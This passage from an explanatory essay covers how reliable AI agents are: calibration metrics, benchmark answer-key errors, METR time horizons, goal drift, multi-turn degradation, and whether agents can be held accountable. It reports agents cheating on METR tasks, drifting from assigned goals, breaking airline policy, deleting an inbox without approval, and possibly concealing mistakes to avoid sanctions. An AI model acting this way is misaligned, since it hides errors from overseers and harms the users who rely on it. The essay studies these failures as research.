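Raj and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. In their experiments, new wording did limited damage, but changing the tool format could be disastrous. The Princeton team had mostly changed how data looked when the agent read it, and where they renamed a tool's parameters, their software translated the new names back before running the call. Raj and colleagues instead required the agent to write its tool calls in XML, which one model could barely do. Together, the studies suggest that agents can read data in an unfamiliar layout but may fail when they have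 to write in one.

### Calibration and discrimination

The study scores an agent's stated confidence on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A tester groups runs by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded, and averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration score is 1 minus this average. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

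Suppose two agents each handle ten refund requests for an airline and get seven right. The first reports 70% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is no better than chance. The second reports 95% on the seven it got right and 85% on the three it got wrong. It is overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.71, but its discrimination is perfect. The airline could catch all three of the second agent's mistakes by having staff check every request with confidence below 90%, but it couldn't use the first agent's confidence to choose which requests to check.

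The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.78, so this score barely distinguishes them.

Calibration has improved in recent models. On τ-bench it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and Rabanser and colleagues single out the Claude models as well calibrated. Most errors are toward overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

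Part of the improvement may have little to do with self-knowledge. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence after every task. If it succeeds 16.7% of the time, as Claude 3 Haiku did on average, its calibration score is 0.37 and its Brier score is 0.46. If it succeeds 80% of the time, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did, the scores improve to 1.00 and 0.84. The agent is no better at judging its own work, but its success rate now matches its stated confidence. The real Gemini 3.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination of only 0.54, so a similar effect may have raised its Brier score.

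Discrimination on τ-bench rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for the same two models, and Rabanser and colleagues found no general improvement there. They suggest that a customer's replies in τ-bench may help the agent guess whether it has succeeded, while a web search offers no such feedback.

The researchers asked the agents directly because companies that sell access to leading models usually don't expose the internal probabilities that other methods need. A separate model that judged the whole trajectory might predict failures better, but it would cost more and take longer.

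### Broken rules

Newer models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The difference between the two GPT models is one run out of 78 (four versus five), which is too small to conclude that GPT-5.5 is worse. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

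Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were of low or moderate severity. Their scale weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 on τ-bench means its violating runs had an average weight of 0.6, slightly above medium. Five runs are too few to establish how severe its violations usually are, but they don't support the idea that its rare mistakes are minor.

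Almost every agent had a perfect or nearly perfect safety score on GAIA, where agents only answer questions and so have few opportunities to do harm. Averaging an agent's safety scores on the two benchmarks therefore makes it look safer than it was on the other benchmark, where it could change customers' bookings.

These results rely on GPT-4o's judgement. The researchers gave it detailed instructions to prevent false alarms. For example, they told it not to flag an agent for showing customers their own data or for refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids.

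### How faulty answer keys distorted the scores

The page for the corrected set lists several kinds of error in the 24 airline tasks that the study leaves out: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, tasks that no agent could complete because the dates had passed, and keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. Some of those keys required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it must not cancel, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

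In an earlier edition of the dashboard, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones. If both figures come from the same runs, its success rate on the faulty tasks was about 34%.

The errors also made the agent look worse at judging itself. Its calibration score was 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the corrected set, and its discrimination score rose from 0.62 to 0.75. If an agent does a task correctly and says it is confident, but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, the result counts as overconfidence.

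Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent fails a task with an impossible answer key in every run and the formula counts that as perfectly consistent, so repeating the test does not reveal the mistake.

### Whether "small improvements" depends on the weights

The published overall score is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective. The table recalculates the overall score under three other choices, using the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks.

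| | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Success rate | 16.7% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Published overall score | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
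| Overall, with half the weight on consistency | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Overall, with safety as a fourth equal part | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Overall, with discrimination instead of the Brier score | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The published score is 0.16 higher for Gemini 3.5 Flash than for Claude 3 Haiku, and about four-fifths of that gain comes from predictability. The gain shrinks to 0.02 if discrimination replaces the Brier score, and adding safety to the published score raises it to 0.18. It is 0.05 for consistency alone and 0.38 for the Brier score alone.

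It is also hard to judge whether a gain on this scale is small. All 15 agents have overall scores between 0.69 and 0.87, so a gain of 0.16 covers most of the range. The range is narrow partly because even the weakest agents score well on the mild robustness tests. The study plots reliability beside accuracy and reports that accuracy climbs faster, but the two scales have no common unit, so comparing their slopes proves little.

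"Small improvements" is therefore a fair description of the changes in consistency, and in discrimination on GAIA. It understates the gains in calibration and in following the airline's rules, even if some of the calibration gain comes from higher accuracy.

Individual comparisons also depend on which score is used. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's overall score was 0.79, up from 0.72 for GPT-5.2, mainly because it handled faults and rewording better. Its consistency barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.61, and according to the dashboard it is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

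### Two objections

The argument for measuring reliability separately, even as agents become more capable, is that capability ensures reliability only at 100% accuracy, as already described. Rabanser and colleagues add that agents are unlikely to reach 100% soon on the tasks that matter, because researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

The dashboard's results partly support both sides. The four most accurate agents also have the highest outcome consistency, which suggests that capability helps. But GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA than some weaker models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely distinguishes its successes from its failures despite having the highest success rate. Measuring these properties directly is therefore better than inferring them from capability.

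The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that always follows one plan may get stuck when the plan fails. Training an agent to be consistent could also discourage it from trying new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say that users can reweight the measures or leave out any that do not suit their purpose.

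That answer works well for trajectories, where variety may be harmless or useful, but less well for outcomes. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although nearly everyone would prefer the improved agent. Testers can avoid this problem by always reporting consistency together with the success rate. Flexible weights also allow a company to choose the ones that favour its own agent, and overall scores with different weights are not comparable.

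### What the study leaves open

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. Neither includes large software projects, for example. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so a difference of a few hundredths between two agents' scores may be due to one or two tasks.

The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark, so the scores describe each model in that setup. While checking the GAIA scaffold for cheating, they found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The final version fixes this, but a fault in the scaffold can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model. They plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex.

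The dashboard covers no model released after May 2026, so its findings may not hold for newer models. The 2026 models it includes are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The team says it has not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

The runs were also short, limited to ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline task. Agents that work for hours have more time to accumulate errors, and these tests did not measure how consistent such agents are.

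## Whether agents stay consistent over long tasks and long periods

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it more chances to make one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 69 steps succeeds only about half the time (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50). At 99.9% per step, the success rate falls to one half after 693 steps.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. All three assumptions can be false for real agents.

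Steps aren't independent if one misunderstanding spoils many of them. Suppose an airline's agent misreads the insurance rule in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong. Its average success rate per step is 99%, and 99% of its runs succeed, however long they are. If its steps failed independently at the same rate, longer runs would succeed less often.

Unequal risk has the opposite effect. If 68 steps never fail and the 69th succeeds 31% of the time, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but only 31% of runs succeed.

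An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes completes about 71% of 69-step runs instead of 50%. Coding agents can often do this because they can run tests and try again. An agent that issues refunds for an airline has less opportunity, because the airline may not get back money refunded by mistake.

### The constant-risk model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

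A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

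success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

By the same formula, the horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 90% horizon is 0.15h. The 99% horizon is about h/69, so an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes.

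Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. In this model, one 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row, so it doesn't matter how the task is divided. If the model is right, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, though he did not run a formal comparison. The curve did not fit the results for people. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the curve predicts a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Ord also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which would make the overall success rate fall more slowly with task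 length even if each person's risk of failure were constant.

### Comparing the model with METR's figures

The constant-risk model fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's first study, fairly well, but it fit later AI models much worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From that 50% horizon, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks.

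| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on METR's curve | 80% horizon under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 3 h 51 min |

The first two rows come from METR's original set of tasks and the third from a larger set. The 70 minutes is calculated from an adjusted figure of 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR (2026) reports is 9% higher than the unadjusted one.

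It is tempting to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 is good at long tasks and unreliable on short ones. But METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It fits one curve to each model's results on all tasks,

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and reads both horizons from it. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5's figures imply a β of about 0.58, whereas a ratio of 0.32 between the horizons would need about 1.22. So the shortfall means that the fitted curve is shallow, and there are several possible reasons for that.

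Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks are real, and they matter to a company that gives an agent thousands of short jobs, but they don't show that the agent would fail a fifth of all half-hour tasks.

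A mistake in METR's calculation also contributed. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's figures in the table predate the correction.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Its correction for these errors, which it calls very uncertain, changes Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is then 17% of the 50% horizon, up from 10% but still well below 32%.

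### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

If the risk isn't constant, it might fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. Its formula is

success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the timescale and κ the direction of the risk. The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and suggested that people are better at correcting errors.

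Because of this, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to the human value because of the gap between its horizons, and was puzzled that its κ was similar to those of other models.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. If the Weibull curve's shape parameter κ is 0.6, an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 15 seconds, compared with about four minutes under constant risk. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

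However, a falling curve doesn't show that the risk of failure falls within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes, half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 1,000 minutes, and the risk within each task is constant. About a quarter of runs fail on 10-minute tasks. But lengthening the tasks from 100 to 110 minutes loses less than 1% of the remaining successes, because almost all of them are on easy tasks. The combined curve looks as if the agent became more reliable with time. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

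In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if β is below 1, curves like METR's can't show whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task, because all three can produce such curves. Repeated runs give more information. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it holds for their average. If two successes are more common than one success at the longer task, the risk is rising, at least under Zhao's assumptions.

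When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the original data, comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising risk for all five of the strongest models. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, where the same comparison showed a rising risk for three of five strong models. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models showed a rising risk.

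Even a clear result could be explained either by mistakes accumulating during a task or by longer tasks being harder per minute. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao's preprint gives reason to doubt that agents become more reliable as they work, but it is weak evidence that they become less reliable.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's repeated runs on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which estimates that agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs when tasks are about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks would have to be four times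 shorter. A company that needs an agent to succeed every time should therefore give it much shorter tasks than its published horizon suggests.

A more direct method is to record when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses episodes of up to 20 steps, which end early if the agent makes a certain kind of claim. For each step, it calculates the chance that an agent still running will make such a claim. If 10 of 100 agents stop at the first step and 9 of the remaining 90 at the second, the risk is 10% at both steps. Unlike METR's curve, this method can compare early and late steps of the same task, though differences between agents can still make the risk appear to fall.

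### METR's newest figures

Recent models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

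The 50% horizon that METR (2026) reported in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The horizons also apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained software work that a program can grade. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. It also notes that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. If price reflects working time, a curve based on task length will not predict success on those jobs either.

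Everyday work may be even harder for agents. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take, and an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster.

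### Drifting away from a goal

A horizon shows whether the agent finished the task, but an agent can finish while pursuing a different goal from the one it was given. Researchers call this goal drift.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) describes tests for goal drift in a simulated stock market. In one, an agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as keeping the emissions of its investments low, and the simulation then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. In another, the agent had to pursue profit for a time as a means to its assigned goal, then switch back to that goal.

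All the agents drifted under pressure, but by very different amounts. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was worse when the agent had spent longer on the temporary goal, which suggests that agents tend to continue the patterns in their own history. The agents also drifted in both directions, so they were not just reverting to a goal they preferred.

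Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the experiment with a fictional hedge fund and found that most leading models kept to their goal. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued in the same direction instead of correcting it. This could happen if a company starts a project with a cheap model and then hands it to a better one. The better model might have done well from the beginning, but it may repeat the mistakes in the record it inherits.

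The same paper warns that an agent that never drifts from its original goal might also resist legitimate attempts to change it.

### Instructions that arrive over several turns

Agents also become less consistent when they learn only gradually what a user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or querying a database into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once.

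The researchers repeated each conversation to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured a model's ability by its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Ability fell by about 15% while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

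The main cause was that models guessed at missing details, committed to an early answer and kept building on it after new information contradicted it. Models did nearly as well as before when they received all the pieces of the split instructions in one message, so splitting the instructions did little harm by itself. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with all the requirements in the first message. These results come from conversations with models from 2025 and earlier, not runs by today's agents, but an agent that talks to customers faces the same difficulty.

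### Running a simulated business

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can do simple work for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A full run can use more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. Every model had some runs that collapsed. Collapses typically began when the agent misread a delivery date and tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived. One agent decided the daily fee was theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

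These collapses had no clear connection to when the agent's context window filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause. They look more like the failures in the multi-turn experiments, in which an early mistake became the basis for everything that followed.

Newer models do far better. Vending-Bench 2, a harder version released in late 2025, simulates a year and again gives the agent $500 to start. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in early 2026. These averages show that agents can now run the business for a year, but not how the worst runs ended.

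### How a summary can remove an instruction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run may exceed it. Many scaffolds handle this by having the model summarise the earlier part of the run, then replacing the original text with the summary.

Summarizing an agent's context can remove a standing instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a customer database and adds, in the third message, "Don't delete anything until I've approved it." Two hundred steps later, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary. The model lists the files it has examined and the duplicates it has found, but leaves out the condition. From then on, the agent has no record of the condition and may start deleting duplicates. This wouldn't be deliberate disobedience, because nothing in the new context would show that an instruction was missing. In 2026, an agent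 began deleting a user's inbox, and the user blamed this mechanism.

The risk compounds, as other errors do. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Scaffolds normally send the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, to the model in full at every step, so summarizing the conversation doesn't remove a rule placed there. A rule that a user mentions in conversation can usually be lost when the conversation is summarized. Restricting permissions is safer still, because an agent without access to the delete command can't use it, whatever the summary omits.

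### Changes from one date to another

An agent can also change between runs, for example when the model behind it is updated under the same name. Such an update can break the agent without making the model less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily remove these, but software that ran the answer directly would have stopped working.

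Faults in a company's servers can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. If a user's request went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

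Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Recovery is good for users, but it meant that a test that checked only final results missed the fault.

Changing the scaffold can also affect some models' performance and not others'. When METR moved its tests to different software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new one. The other three models showed no significant difference.

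A model's score can change just because the test did. When METR expanded its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Anyone who compares scores from two dates needs to know whether the tasks were the same.

The outside world changes too. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician then follows it, even though each part of the system has worked as designed. The airline's refund agent would have the same problem if the airline changed its insurance rule but did not update the policy text that the agent reads.

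Agents that keep notes between sessions also change their behavior as they gain experience. Two copies of a refund agent that start out identical could handle the same request differently a month later because they saved different notes. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers treat each update such a system makes to itself as a new version and test it again before relying on it.

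## What accountability means and whether an AI agent can bear it

The definition of accountability given earlier, with its duty to explain and its possible consequences, follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor can be a person or an organisation. Bovens uses the term "forum" for whoever can question and judge the actor, such as a manager, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist.

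Bovens was writing about European officials, but the definition also fits the airline with the refund agent. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can take the airline to a small-claims tribunal. The airline then has to justify the refusal, and the tribunal can question its reasons and order it to pay.

Accountability requires an obligation to explain. An airline that voluntarily issues a press release has not accounted for anything, because it chose what to disclose and nobody could question it. Accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens replies that without possible consequences the actor is only supplying information. The forum need not impose any. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting redress,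 and because a forum can also reward good conduct.

In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation or official. The two are easy to confuse in software. A company that calls its agent accountable because the agent keeps good records is praising a quality of the agent, which doesn't mean that anyone has to answer for what the agent does.

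### How accountability differs from blame, liability and traceability

Suppose the airline decides that insured economy customers may now cancel for any reason. The employee who normally updates the agent's policy text is off sick, and the manager has not arranged a replacement. The agent, working from the old text, refuses a refund to a customer who is entitled to one.

Causal responsibility is a very broad category that covers everything that helped cause the refusal, including the agent, the old text and the employee's absence. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example in which a bus passenger leaves a seat empty, which leads the two strangers on either side of it to meet and later marry. The passenger is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody would ask the passenger to account for it.

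Moral blame is narrower. The employee did nothing wrong by falling ill. The manager may deserve blame, unless nobody had told her the rule was changing. Legal liability can exist without any blame, since the airline may owe the customer the money even if all its staff behaved reasonably.

The refusal is traceable if the records show which version of the policy text the agent read and who was in charge of that text. If the airline publishes those records, the refusal is also transparent. But nobody has yet had to answer for it. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not create one.

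The manager is accountable if, for example, the airline's board can make her explain why nobody updated the text and discipline her if the explanation is poor. If the airline instead paid the customer at once without looking into the matter, it would settle its liability but leave the error unexplained.

Accountability also differs from responsiveness because, in Bovens's sense, it concerns what an actor has already done. An agent that reverses its refusal as soon as the customer quotes the new rule has responded well to feedback, but nobody has accounted for the original mistake.

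### The argument that an agent cannot be accountable

The law firm Baker Botts credits IBM with the observation, in 1979, that a computer cannot be accountable. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. An accountable actor must be able to explain its conduct and must be open to sanction.
2. An agent can produce explanations, but it has no money, job, reputation or freedom to lose, so a sanction has nothing to reach.
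3. An agent therefore cannot be accountable, and accountability for its actions must rest with people.

An agent can explain itself, but Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasons. People do this too, which is one reason courts and auditors check explanations against records. A forum can check an agent's explanations in the same way, so unreliable explanations do not by themselves disqualify an agent.

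The obligation to explain is harder to meet. An agent usually answers when asked a question, but this doesn't show that it is obliged to. A manager who refuses to answer the board may lose her job. If she faced no penalty for refusing, the board could only request an answer. So the duty to explain also depends on whether someone can sanction the actor.

#### Whether retraining or withdrawal is a sanction

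A company can retrain an agent that makes mistakes, take away its refund tool or stop using it. Bovens's wording is broad enough to include these consequences of the agent's conduct. But a car maker that recalls a model with faulty brakes is also acting on what the cars did, and it is repairing the cars, not holding them to account. A sanction differs from a repair because the actor can see it coming and behave differently as a result, as when a manager who may lose her bonus checks the policy text before anything goes wrong.

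Software could in principle meet this condition. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to try to avoid sanctions by prioritising the goals it may have to answer for and spending more resources on them. An engineer could build such an agent by including a penalty in whatever it is designed to maximise. If a language model makes fewer mistakes when its instructions mention retraining, the threat has at least one effect of a sanction.

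That effect may be unwelcome. An agent can avoid penalties by making fewer mistakes or by concealing them. Cranefield and Oren cite research which found that people who expect to answer for their decisions take fewer risks and become more cautious about change. They think software designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem, because it comes from human psychology. This seems optimistic. Even without human psychology, a delivery robot that loses points each time it reports a late delivery can easily keep its score high by not reporting them.

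#### Whether a sanction must be felt

Bovens's definition of accountability does not mention suffering, and deterrence requires only that the prospect of a penalty changes what the actor does. If a sanction does have to hurt, then whether an agent can be accountable depends on whether it has experiences, and there is no accepted test for that. People who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer will want a sanction that hurts. A customer who is owed a refund probably won't need that, but the family of someone who died because of an agent's mistake might.

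Corporations are the best evidence that a sanction need not be felt. A company feels nothing when a court fines it, yet it is widely accepted that companies can be accountable, and Bovens includes organisations among his actors. The comparison with AI agents is limited, however. A fine reduces a company's assets, which gives its owners and managers a reason to prevent the next offence. An agent owns nothing, so the company that runs it would pay any fine.

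A company also stays the same company from the offence to the penalty. It is unclear what the forum should punish when the offender is an agent. The run that refused the refund is over, and the scaffold belongs to the airline. The underlying model may also power agents at a thousand other businesses, and withdrawing it would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the refusal.

Shavit and colleagues mention proposals to make AI agents legal persons and require them to carry insurance. People harmed by an agent would then have a fund to claim from. But a company would still pay the premiums, and if they rose after an accident, people at the company would decide whether to improve the agent or switch it off.

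The second step of the argument therefore holds for current agents, though for practical reasons that could change. The third step is weaker, because even if an agent cannot be accountable, it's possible that no person is either.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines can act in ways nobody is responsible for. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

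For ordinary products, this principle divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected that. For a complicated machine, an operating manual specifies what the machine will do. This gives control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the machine on.

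A machine that changes its own rules during use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system in an office tower learns from traffic and adjusts itself to reduce waiting times. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since it was installed, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so its errors are part of its normal operation. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which no one has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he considers stopping unrealistic.

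His machines kept learning during use, while the model inside a refund agent normally stays fixed until someone updates it. The problem still applies, because nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, and Shavit and colleagues accept that a developer cannot guarantee how a model will behave once other companies and users rely on it.

#### Replies to Matthias

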